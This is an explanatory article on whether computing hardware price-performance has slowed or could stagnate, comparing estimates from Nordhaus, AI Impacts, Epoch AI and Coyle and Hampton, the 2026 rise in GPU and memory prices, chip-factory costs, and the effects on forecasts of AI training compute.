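# Could computing hardware stagnate, and what would that do to forecasts of AI compute?

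## What would it mean for computing hardware to stagnate?

Computing hardware is the physical equipment that performs computation, especially the processor chips in computers, phones and data centres. It has become faster and cheaper for as long as electronic computers have existed. The US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) describes computer performance as growing exponentially throughout the twentieth century. Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) extend that trend to estimate when the computation that a capable AI system needs will become affordable. Hardware stagnation means that the trend slows or stops. Physical limits could cause this, as could a change in what buyers and engineers want, for instance if battery life comes to matter more to them than speed.

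"Hardware" has many measurable properties, though, and they do not all stop together.

### The measures

The basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. The legal definition in the European Union's AI Act is slightly wider and also includes assignments of such numbers (European Commission, *Article 3*). A multiplication followed by an addition usually counts as two FLOP, as in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. A FLOP count is an amount of computation, while FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip does per second. The common spelling "FLOPS" can refer to either.

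One chip can have several speeds, because arithmetic on shorter numbers is easier. According to Nvidia, Rubin, the AI chip it announced in January 2026, does 33 trillion FLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, 130 trillion on 32-bit numbers and 4,000 trillion on 16-bit numbers. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports 50,000 trillion on a 4-bit format, about 1,500 times the 64-bit speed. Rubin is an accelerator, a chip specialised for some kinds of calculation. A general-purpose processor, such as a laptop's CPU, runs any program reasonably well. The usual measure of speed for older general-purpose machines is MIPS, millions of instructions per second.

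Price-performance is computing power per dollar of hardware, adjusted for inflation, and whether it has stagnated can depend on how computing power is measured. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*, a survey from late 2017 by a project that studies AI forecasting, found that the price-performance of graphics chips (GPUs) was still improving for 32-bit arithmetic, but for 64-bit arithmetic it had made no progress in five years and had become worse. AI Impacts guessed that designers were giving up 64-bit speed, which buyers of these chips seldom needed, in favour of 32-bit speed.

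Energy efficiency is the amount of computation per unit of energy, measured in FLOP per joule or, equivalently, FLOP/s per watt. It affects price as well as battery life. A chip turns all the power it draws into heat, so a system that draws more power needs more power-supply and cooling equipment. By 2011, the National Research Council considered that power already limited performance per dollar for many computers.

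### Clock speed stopped and transistor counts did not

Moore's law describes only the number of transistors (the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits) on a chip, not its speed, power or price. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed in 1965 that this number was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the pace to every two years (MIT Technology Review, *Moore's Law Is Dead. Now What?*, 2016).

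For about three decades a separate regularity, Dennard scaling, turned smaller transistors into faster chips that ran no hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out in 1974 what happens when engineers shrink a transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor. The National Research Council goes through the arithmetic for a typical factor of 1.4 per process node (a generation of chip manufacturing technology):

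- Each transistor takes up half the area (1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 2), so twice as many fit on a chip.
- Each switches 1.4 times faster, so the chip's clock, the pulse that sets the pace of its steps, can run 1.4 times faster.
- The energy of one switching event is proportional to capacitance (how much charge the circuit stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. Both quantities fall by 1.4, so the energy falls by 1.4³, or about 2.7.

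Twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often and using 1/2.7 of the energy per switch, drew the same power as before. A chip of the same size therefore did nearly three times as much switching without producing more heat.

This scaling broke down because the voltage could not keep falling at the same rate. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows about tenfold for every 100 millivolts that engineers take off the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on. Leakage was negligible when thresholds were around 800 millivolts, but by the 90-nanometre node, in the early 2000s, it was affecting the power of the whole chip, and engineers all but stopped lowering the voltage. The energy per switching event then falls by a factor of only 1.4 per node. If a designer still raises the clock speed by a factor of 1.4, the same power budget runs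 no more transistors than before, and performance grows by a factor of 1.4 per node instead of almost three.

In the 1990s, designers raised clock speeds faster than Dennard's rule allowed by having chips do less work in each clock cycle. This pushed power towards 130 watts, which the National Research Council gives as the physical limit for air cooling.

Growth in clock speed stopped abruptly. In 2002, some people predicted that processors would run at 30 gigahertz (30 billion ticks per second) by 2010. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* (2014) compares a 2004 Intel Pentium 4, at 3.8 gigahertz, with a 2014 Intel Core i7, at 4.0 gigahertz and up to 4.4 in bursts. The basic clock speed rose by about 5%, while the number of transistors grew elevenfold, from roughly 125 million to 1.4 billion, and the power rating fell from 115 to 88 watts. Transistor counts kept rising after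 that. Karl Rupp's *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data* shows them still on the exponential line in 2018. NVIDIA's Rubin has 336 billion, although these are spread over two large pieces of silicon in one package, so the comparison with a desktop processor is loose.

The extra transistors went largely into additional cores, which are complete processors on the same chip. More cores help only programs that can split their work into parts that run at the same time. The National Research Council shows that performance on standard benchmarks for a single stream of instructions grew by more than 50% a year until about 2004 and much more slowly afterwards. Yet computing power per dollar kept rising. In 2014, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber plotted inflation-adjusted MIPS per dollar in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* and found the exponential trend intact, ten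 years after clock speed had stopped growing exponentially. A forecaster who measured hardware progress by clock speed would have declared stagnation far too early.

### Growth rates and how to convert them

Writers on this subject state growth as a yearly percentage, a doubling time or a number of years per order of magnitude (a factor of ten). If a quantity multiplies by *g* each year, so that 26% growth means *g* = 1.26, then:

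- doubling time in years = log 2 ÷ log *g*
- years per factor of ten = log 10 ÷ log *g*, which is 3.32 times the doubling time
- yearly growth factor *g* = 10^(1/*T*), where *T* is the number of years per factor of ten

AI Impacts gives two rates that make useful test cases. Computing power per dollar grew tenfold about every 4 years over the 25 years before 2017, but in the years just before 2017, the cheapest GPUs were improving at a rate of only tenfold every 10 to 16 years. For the faster rate, *g* = 10^(1/4) = 1.78, or about 78% a year. For the slower one, *g* is between 10^(1/16) = 1.15 and 10^(1/10) = 1.26.

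| Rate | Growth per year | Doubling time | Years per factor of ten | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, 25-year trend (AI Impacts) | 78% | 1.2 years | 4 | 100,000-fold |
| Moore's law (transistors per chip) | 41% | 2.0 years | 6.6 | 1,000-fold |
| GPU price-performance, fast end (AI Impacts) | 26% | 3.0 years | 10 | 100-fold |
| GPU price-performance, slow end (AI Impacts) | 15% | 4.8 years | 16 | 18-fold |

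In this subject, "stagnation" often refers to growth that is merely much slower than before. If computing per dollar grew 15% a year, which would be very fast in most industries, computing after two decades would still be more than 5,000 times as expensive as if the 78% trend had continued.

### Slowdown, plateau and pause

The three forms of stagnation are easiest to tell apart on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the vertical axis represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Growth at a constant percentage makes a straight line, and faster growth makes a steeper one.

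In a slowdown, growth continues at a lower rate. Muehlhauser and Rieber take the example of DRAM, the main working memory of computers, from a standard textbook. For twenty years manufacturers quadrupled the capacity of their chips every three years (59% a year). From 1998 capacity doubled every two years (41% a year), and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once (19% a year).

In a plateau, a metric grows ever more slowly as it approaches a ceiling that it never crosses. The textbook example is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and almost indistinguishable from an exponential early on. Clock speed since 2004 looks like this, and so does the power a chip draws, which rose exponentially for years until cooling limited it.

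In a pause, growth stops and later resumes at its old rate, so the trend line flattens and then continues, shifted to the right by the length of the interruption. The cost of hard-drive storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose for a time and were still comparatively flat in 2014, when Muehlhauser and Rieber could say only that the floods had slowed the trend "at least for now". During a flat stretch, nobody can tell from the chart which of the three forms it belongs to.

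These forms of stagnation have very different consequences for a forecast. Suppose price-performance has been rising tenfold every 4 years, and an application becomes affordable after a thousandfold rise. On trend, that takes 12 years. A five-year pause makes it 17, and delays any other target that falls after the pause by the same five years. A slowdown to tenfold every 12 years makes it 36, and the delay grows with the size of the target, from 8 years for a tenfold rise to 24 for a thousandfold one. If price-performance levels off at a hundred times its present value, gains in price-performance alone never make the application affordable.

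### From chips to training compute

Training is the process that fits an AI model to data, and training compute is the total number of FLOP it takes for one model. It breaks down into a product:

**training compute = money spent on hardware time × FLOP per dollar × share of peak speed achieved**

This is a physical calculation restated in dollars. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page multiplies the chips' running time by their peak FLOP/s and by utilisation, the share of that peak which the run achieved. Its worked example is ImageGPT, an image-generating model from 2020, whose developer reported about 2,500 days of work on a V100, an Nvidia accelerator with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI assumes 30% utilisation and gets 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. At a hypothetical price of $1 per chip-hour, the run costs $60,000 and each dollar buys 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP at peak speed. Multiplying these two figures by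 30% utilisation again gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

For a company that owns its chips, the cost of an hour of use is the purchase price spread over the chip's working life, plus electricity, cooling and other running costs. FLOP per dollar therefore rises in step with price-performance as long as working life stays the same and running costs fall at a similar rate. Better energy efficiency lowers the electricity and cooling bills.

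Progress in chips enters this product only through FLOP per dollar. Spending can grow without it, since a company can always use more chips or run them for longer. Epoch AI finds that both have contributed to the growth of training compute, alongside faster chips. But its breakdown is in physical units, so a chip with twice the speed at twice the price counts as faster hardware even though it adds nothing to FLOP per dollar. Utilisation has little room to grow, because large runs typically achieve 30 to 50% of peak and even perfect use would yield a one-time gain of two- to threefold. Better memory and networking can raise utilisation somewhat, but it rose by only about 1.1 times a year among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had figures, and forecasters tend to hold it constant.

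If FLOP per dollar stopped improving, training compute would keep growing at the same rate as spending until money ran short. How much a hardware slowdown matters depends on how much of the growth in compute was coming from hardware improvements.

Growth rates matter to forecasters because they affect when a capability is expected to arrive. If a capability needs a known amount of training compute, the wait in years is the logarithm of the required increase divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI has listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a capability needs a thousand times as much compute as Grok 4. At fivefold growth a year, the wait is 4.3 years. If spending is frozen and FLOP per dollar rises tenfold every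 4 years, the wait is 12 years. If FLOP per dollar takes 10 to 16 years to rise tenfold, the wait is 30 to 48 years.

Recent forecasts work on the same principle but combine more factors. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow 2.25 times a year and the leading company's share of it 1.5 times a year. That company's computing power would therefore grow about 3.4 times a year, a fortyfold increase by December 2027.

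Slow growth also magnifies other errors in the forecast. A forecaster who is wrong by a factor of ten about the compute a capability needs will miss the date by 1.4 years if compute grows fivefold a year, and by 16 years if it grows tenfold every 16 years.

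## Has computing power per dollar already slowed?

Growth in computing power per dollar has already slowed for general-purpose processors. One careful measurement puts it at 57% a year in the early 2000s and only about 3% a year after 2015. The slowdown is milder for graphics chips and AI accelerators, and estimates of its size depend on the analyst's choice of chips, prices, speed tests and starting year.

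### The record up to the early 2000s

The economist William Nordhaus published one of the standard long series on the cost of computing in 2001. He measured every machine's speed in a common unit, a weighted mix of additions and multiplications (a million of them per second is roughly 1 MIPS), and adjusted costs with the consumer price index. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), which compares several such series, reports that computing power per dollar in his series grew by an average of 55% a year since 1940, or a factor of ten about every five years. Growth was below 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s, and around 80% a year from 1980 until he wrote.

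Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom repeated the exercise in 2008 for a roadmap to whole brain emulation, a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular brain, using a separate collection of processor prices by John McCallum. MIPS per dollar rose tenfold every 5.6 years (51% a year), with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 5.9 years. FLOP/s per dollar, measured on the LINPACK benchmark, took 7.7 years to rise tenfold (35% a year), with a wider interval of 6.5 to 9.2 years. They also found that growth was slow in the 1970s and 1980s, then accelerated to tenfold every 3.5 years at the end of their series.

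Computing power per dollar grew tenfold every four years only during the fast part of the record, though many forecasters came to treat that pace as normal. At 30% a year, tenfold growth takes almost nine years. Growth stayed at or below 30% a year for about two decades and then sped up again, which is some reason not to assume that any later slow decade is permanent.

Some of the agreement between the long series comes from shared data. Nordhaus took much of his data from the roboticist Hans Moravec, as did Koh and Magee. Muehlhauser and Rieber then extended Koh and Magee's dataset for their 2014 chart.

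### Was growth faster than exponential?

One reading of this history is that acceleration is the rule and slow decades are the exceptions. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested it on six series from Koh and Magee, covering the performance and the cost of data storage, data transmission and computation. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. They kept only the record-setters, meaning technologies that no earlier one had beaten, and fitted a curve that includes exponential growth as a special case:

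*y*(*t*) = (1 + λ(α + β*t*))^(1/λ)

Here *y* is performance, *t* is time, and α and β set the level and the pace. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes an ordinary exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks every year by 0.69 years times the size of λ. With λ = −0.1, for example, a doubling time of two years would shrink by about 25 days each year and reach zero after 29 years. Nagy and colleagues found a negative λ in all six series and could reject plain exponential growth in each.

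Growth of this kind must eventually break down, as they point out, because a doubling time of zero means infinite performance. Their data could not have shown a breakdown in the mid-2000s, because Koh and Magee published the dataset in 2006, just after Dennard scaling ended. The data also fit two ordinary exponentials joined at a break, with faster growth after it. This model scored slightly better than the smoothly accelerating curve on five of the six series, though the differences were too small to show which is right. Nordhaus, too, later placed a major break around the Second World War. If the growth rate jumped once in the 1940s instead of rising steadily, the nineteenth-century data give no reason to expect doubling times to keep getting shorter today.

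*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress is still accelerating. It contends that a short data series captures only one technology, such as the GPU, whose progress naturally flattens before another technology takes over. Its author extended a chart by the futurist Ray Kurzweil to 2023, fitted a curve by eye and got a current doubling time of 0.93 years. At that pace, price-performance would have risen about eightfold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Epoch AI's measurements for AI chips, discussed below, show a rise of about 2.5-fold over the same period. Epoch's figures track the average purchase rather than the best available chip, so the comparison is imperfect, but the gap is large.

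### Evidence of slower growth after 2005

AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) estimated that GPU performance per dollar grows tenfold every 10 to 16 years. It used launch prices and theoretical peak speeds (what a chip could do if every arithmetic unit were always busy) from Wikipedia. As a check, AI Impacts collected old copies of a web page where PassMark, a benchmarking company, lists the GPUs with the best scores per dollar. It tracked the 95th percentile of the top 50 to avoid outliers, and found that performance per dollar grew at a rate of tenfold every 12 years.

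Two measures with different weaknesses gave similar answers, which is reassuring, but neither showed a slowdown between 2011 and 2017. The slowdown appears only in comparison with older series, which cover machines other than GPUs and use other tests. Grace (2017), who led the work, thought the difference in measures probably did not explain the slowdown, but she called that conclusion tentative. She also called the price data a mess and said that noise in them could hide half an order of magnitude of real progress over a few years. AI Impacts warned that its researchers had looked for mistakes whenever a result seemed unbelievable, so any remaining mistakes probably made the results look plausible.

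Epoch AI's 2022 paper *Trends in GPU price-performance* used a larger dataset, with 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It found that FLOP/s per dollar at 32-bit precision doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72), or grew about 33% a year and tenfold every 8.2 years. This growth is faster than AI Impacts found but less than half the yearly rate of the 1980s and 1990s.

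The Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, come closest to a before-and-after comparison with a single yardstick. For CPUs they used SPEC benchmarks, industry-standard tests built from real applications, and matched the scores to chip prices from 2000 to 2022. Two of the four tests measure how fast a machine finishes one task, and two measure throughput, the number of tasks it completes in a given time, which rewards chips with many cores. For GPUs they reused Epoch AI's data. They state their results as yearly falls in the base-10 logarithm of cost, which look like percentages and are easy to misread. Converted into ordinary growth in computing per dollar, they are:

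| Period | CPUs, average of four tests | CPUs, the two throughput tests | GPUs, 32-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 57% a year | 80–82% | no data |
| 2005–2015 | 23% | 27–29% | 39% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 10–12% | 21% |

The 3% figure is probably too pessimistic, because one of the four tests lowers the average sharply. On that test, which measures the speed of single floating-point tasks, computing became about 15% more expensive every year after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users pushed up the price of chips that do well on it, and pandemic shortages may have raised prices further. Without that test, the average would be about 9%.

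They conclude that the decline in the cost of computing slowed in the mid-2010s and not earlier. Their own price estimates do not fit this well, since CPU growth had already fallen by more than half after 2005. Their separate series on raw performance fits better, since throughput scores kept climbing at roughly the old rate until about 2015. They also chose the break years in advance, 2005 because of the end of Dennard scaling and 2015 to space the periods evenly, so their analysis can show that growth differed between the periods but cannot date the change precisely.

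In their cloud-computing series, prices have also fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. The series covers two popular types of rented Amazon server in Britain, with prices adjusted for performance. Those prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. Competition may explain much of that drop, in which case the later slowdown is weak evidence of a slowdown in chips.

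Muehlhauser and Rieber found that the slowdown in DRAM also showed up in capacity per dollar. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell more slowly after 1990 than in the decade before. Interruptions to such trends can hurt businesses that rely on them. When the Thai floods of 2011 temporarily made hard drives more expensive, the backup company Backblaze and other providers, which had counted on ever cheaper drives, struggled to offer their services at the prices they had planned.

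### AI accelerators since 2023

Epoch AI has since measured the chips that matter most for AI, with a method that avoids some of the older problems. Using estimated sales of 24 accelerators, it divides the total performance sold in each quarter by the total spending, so a chip that nobody buys doesn't affect the result. It measures speed as peak operations per second times the number of bits in the number format. A 4-bit operation therefore counts for a quarter of a 16-bit one, and switching to shorter formats doesn't inflate the figure as it would a plain FLOP count.

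On this measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year after inflation from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). At that rate, it doubles every 1.7 years and grows tenfold every 5.8 years. But until mid-2024, while most of the money went into Nvidia's H100, growth was only 6% a year, which would have looked like stagnation at the time. Growth then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to the next generation, Blackwell.

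Because of this unevenness, a fit to twelve quarters is fragile. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year. But a longer comparison supports the fit's higher figure. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. That makes it 37 times as cost-effective, which over nine years is also growth of 49% a year.

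Energy efficiency has grown at a similar rate. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* found that the FLOP/s per watt of leading accelerators had doubled about every two years, reaching 1.4 trillion for the H100 and 2.1 trillion for Meta's MTIA in a 16-bit format. This estimate predates Blackwell. Raw speed at a fixed 16-bit precision rose somewhat more slowly, by 36% a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

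### Why the estimates differ, and which slowdown survives

| Series | Period | Chips and measure | Growth per year | Years per factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus | 1940–2001 | All computers, standard operations | 55% | 5.3 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | to 2008 | CPUs, MIPS | 51% | 5.6 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | to 2008 | CPUs, FLOP/s on LINPACK | 35% | 7.7 |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | 2000–2014 | CPUs, MIPS | 77% | 4 |
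| AI Impacts | 2011–2017 | Cheapest GPUs, peak FLOP/s | 15–26% | 10–16 |
| Epoch AI | 2006–2021 | All GPUs, peak FLOP/s | 33% | 8.2 |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | CPUs, SPEC benchmarks | 3% | 71 |
| Coyle and Hampton | 2015–2022 | GPUs, peak FLOP/s | 21% | 12 |
| Epoch AI | 2023–2025 | AI accelerators, peak speed × bits | 49% | 5.8 |

The estimated slowdown depends most on the type of chip. From 2015 to 2022, computing power per dollar grew by 21% a year for GPUs and 3% for CPUs, so the overall figure depends on the share of the world's computing assigned to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton had no data on quantities, so they tried several guesses. Overall growth after 2015 was 4% a year if GPUs made up 5% of the total by the end of the period, and 21% if they made up half. The higher figure is only slightly below the 23% of the decade before. With that weighting, nearly all of the slowdown happens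 between 2005 and 2015 and almost none afterward, which is the reverse of what they claim in their abstract.

Analysts also disagree about whether to track the best-value chip or the typical one. Epoch AI found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across all GPUs, but every 2.95 years when it kept only the GPU with the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month. The slower rate means a tenfold improvement every 9.8 years, almost exactly the fast end of AI Impacts' range, which was deliberately based on the cheapest hardware. Much of the apparent conflict between the two organisations may come from this choice. For GPUs popular in machine learning research, the doubling time was shorter, at 2.07 years, but Epoch AI suspected that laboratories had simply started to buy better GPUs.

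Estimates of how quickly GPU price-performance doubles also vary because of data errors and small samples. Before Epoch AI's study, published doubling times ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years. The 1.5-year figure came from a dataset in which Epoch AI found errors, which have since been corrected. Another outlier, 1.8 years for a 16-bit format, was based on nine data points.

Chip prices are hard to determine because most AI chips have no official one. Launch prices leave out later discounts and mark-ups, while archived street prices include clearance sales of old stock. Epoch AI uses estimated transaction prices for Nvidia's chips but procurement costs for Google's and Amazon's, since those companies mostly build chips for themselves. This makes Google's TPU v6e look almost six times as cost-effective as Nvidia's H100, but part of that gap is Nvidia's profit margin. Price comparisons also usually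 leave out electricity and cooling, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes about its widely used chart of Epoch AI's data.

AI Impacts guessed that users get a roughly constant share of a chip's theoretical peak speed, which would leave the trend unchanged. That assumption seems safer for one kind of chip over a few years than across generations, because real performance also depends on memory, networking and software. Benchmarks avoid this problem by measuring real performance, but their results vary with the test. Depending on which of the four SPEC tests is used, the annual change in CPU computing per dollar after 2015 ranges from a 12% rise to a 13% fall.

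The slowdown in general-purpose processors appears whichever of these choices is made. Growth fell after 2005 and again after 2015 on each of the four SPEC tests, although the changes were not statistically significant for the speed of single integer tasks. The main evidence against a slowdown is Muehlhauser and Rieber's finding that MIPS per dollar kept growing exponentially until 2014. But AI Impacts noticed that their series drops sharply in its last few years, and an average over 2000 to 2014 combines the years of fast growth before 2005 with the slower years after.

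The evidence does support a weaker claim, that GPUs and accelerators have improved more slowly than computers did in the 1980s and 1990s. Every GPU estimate in the table is well below 80% a year, and so is the top of the confidence interval for accelerators since 2023. Only one source clearly contradicts this, a Wikipedia list of the cheapest ways to buy a billion FLOP/s, which implies that computing power per dollar grew tenfold every three years from 1997 to 2015. AI Impacts considered the list dubious because its 2015 price was less than a tenth of any that AI Impacts could find.

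The evidence does not support a continuing slowdown in AI hardware. Coyle and Hampton found that annual growth in GPU computing power per dollar fell from 39% to 21% after 2015. Accelerators then improved by 49% a year, close to Nordhaus's average since 1940. Some of that recovery may come from a change in how improvement was measured. Even so, a forecast for the AI chips of 2025 based on the 2017 estimate of 10 to 16 years per tenfold improvement would have been much too pessimistic.

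### Prices rose in 2026

All of these series end before 2026, when the price of AI computing went up. In November, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard of its main estimates, still put growth in chip performance per dollar at 49% a year, but that figure is based on sales data that stop at the end of 2025.

Rental prices were the first to rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis is a chip research firm that surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers and arranges some of these deals itself. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges* (2026) cites sources quoted in the Chinese press who put the rise in China at 20 to 30%.

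Rental prices kept rising after March. UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026) cites an index by the data company Silicon Data, which shows the H100 rising from just under $2 at the start of the year to nearly $3 in August. Another provider, Ornn, measured a smaller rise of 35% for the H100 since January, but 160% for its successor, the H200, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Nvidia told investors in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of H100-generation chips were paying up to twice the original price (ITHome, *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*). Nvidia and the venture capital firm that published Ornn's numbers both benefit if demand looks strong, but every source that tracks the H100, including the sceptical ones, shows its price rising.

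Advertised prices show a less consistent trend. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks listings from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for the newest group of GPUs rose from $2.12 to $5.45 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings change from month to month, so the increase for the newest group partly reflects the arrival of better chips. Advertised prices also react late. SemiAnalysis explains that providers tend not to change them until their machines are full, and that most computing is sold through private contracts.

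Purchase prices then rose too. The Business Times' *Nvidia customers face AI server price hikes of more than 15%* reports that in August 2026, some of Nvidia's largest customers learned that AI servers shipped from early 2027 would in many cases cost over 15% more. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, launched at about $8,565 in March 2025. Nvidia's own marketplace listed it at $16,000 by the time The New Indian Express published *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

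The immediate cause was the rising price of memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly warns biggest customers of 15% price hikes on AI servers* (2026) reports that DRAM contract prices rose 90 to 95% in the first quarter of 2026, and analysts projected a further rise of 58 to 63% in the second. Together, the two increases would triple the price in half a year. Manufacturers had shifted production to high-bandwidth memory for AI chips, which uses about four times as much silicon wafer as ordinary DRAM, and demand for AI servers kept growing faster than supply.

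At an improvement rate of 49% a year, it would take about four months to make up for a 15% higher server price and about ten months to make up for a 38% higher rent. The 87% price increase for the RTX PRO 6000 would take about 19 months, slightly longer than the time between its launch and August 2026, so for buyers of that chip the increase cancelled the improvement that the trend would have brought.

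Price-performance depends on bargaining power as well as engineering, so none of this means that chip technology got worse. Nvidia's gross margin is 75%, which means its products sell for about four times what they cost to produce. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, prices would halve without any technical progress. Prices could also fall if shortages eased, although the market research firm TrendForce expects memory supply to remain tight through 2027.

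If performance per dollar were no higher at the end of 2026 than at the end of 2025, average growth since the start of 2023, measured from the first quarter to the last, would fall from about 40% a year to 28%. That is slightly below the 33% that Epoch AI found for GPUs between 2006 and 2021.

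## Why would buyers' wants affect how fast chips improve?

Strong demand makes chips more expensive in the short run, as buyers of AI hardware found in 2026. Over many years it can make them cheaper, because sales pay for the research and factories behind each new generation. If buyers no longer cared much about extra computing power, chipmakers would have little reason to spend money on providing it, and hardware could stagnate even if further improvement were physically possible.

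Buyers' wants could affect how fast chips improve because each new process node requires a very large investment before anyone can sell a chip made on it. A company makes that investment only if it expects enough sales to earn the money back. Those sales depend on how much buyers will pay for more computing power than they already have.

### What a new generation costs

The consulting firm IBS estimates that a factory for 2-nanometre chips with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion (TechSpot, *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag*). Wafers are the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips. A 3-nanometre factory costs $8 billion less.

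Other published figures range widely because they cover different things. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, is building a plant for its 1.4-nanometre node, A14, at a cost of $48.5 billion, according to TweakTown's *TSMC begins work on 'world's most advanced' chip fab*. Wccftech reports $28.6 billion for three more of TSMC's 2-nanometre facilities, or less than $10 billion each. SpaceX expects to spend $55 billion on the first phases of Terafab, a Texas factory it is planning with Tesla and Intel, and $119 billion if it builds every phase, according to a filing cited by LaPedus in *Foundryecosystem Report*. IBS's estimate is the most useful because it includes a capacity, whereas a "facility" can be one building or a whole campus.

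Capacity for making chips is clearly getting more expensive to build with each generation, though the exact figures are uncertain. On the *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's finance chief said that each unit of capacity costs substantially more to build at 2 nanometres than at 3, and that the later A14 process will cost more still. One reason is the price of the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns. They start at about $180 million each, and LaPedus puts the next generation at $400 million.

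A factory costs about the same whether it runs full or half empty, so the cost per chip depends heavily on sales. Suppose the owner of IBS's $28 billion factory wants to recover the money in five years. At full capacity, it processes 3 million wafers in that time, so each must contribute about $9,300. At half capacity, each must contribute about $18,700. IBS expects TSMC to charge about $30,000 per wafer at this node, so the building and its machines would take up 31% of the price at full capacity and 62% at half capacity, before paying for materials, staff or research.

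Companies that design chips face the same problem. TSMC says that designing a product for an advanced node takes its customers two to three years, and bringing an approved product into volume production takes another one to two. Suppose, for illustration, that a design costs $500 million. That adds $500 to the cost of each chip if the company sells a million, but only $10 if it sells 50 million.

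### Expected sales and the decision to invest

TSMC has to commit most of this money long before it knows what buyers will want. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said that developing a node such as A14, building the capacity and increasing production now takes five to seven years.

When an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, in January 2026 whether demand for AI was real, he answered, "I'm also very nervous about it." TSMC was about to invest $52 to 56 billion in a single year, and Wei said that doing so carelessly would be a disaster for the company. He had spent three or four months questioning his customers and the cloud companies that buy from them, and had checked whether the cloud companies could afford their plans. In July, TSMC raised the budget to $60 to 64 billion, citing customer demand. It also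 announced another $100 billion for Arizona, enough for perhaps four or more factories, on a schedule that Wei said would depend on the market. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that analysts expect the company to invest $75 to 90 billion in 2027.

This is good evidence that expected sales drive investment, but much of that investment goes into making more chips, not better ones. For example, TSMC is adding three factories for its existing 3-nanometre node. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that the company builds or converts nine factory phases a year, up from an average of four. Volume production of A14, however, is still due in 2028. Over the five years to 2025, TSMC spent $167 billion on factories and equipment and $30 billion on research and development. A chipmaker with much lower sales could probably still afford the research, but it would have little reason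 to do it if it did not expect enough orders to fill the factories afterwards.

Buyers also have to value what a new node offers. Compared with the 2-nanometre node, A14 will run 10 to 15% faster at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed, and TSMC expects it to fit close to 20% more circuitry into the same area. If an A14 wafer costs 20% more than a 2-nanometre one, its transistors are no cheaper, and the customer is paying extra only for speed or lower power use. Under Dennard scaling, buyers got more transistors and higher speed together, with no extra heat, so a buyer who wanted any one of these had a reason to upgrade. Progress now depends more on which of these improvements buyers want.

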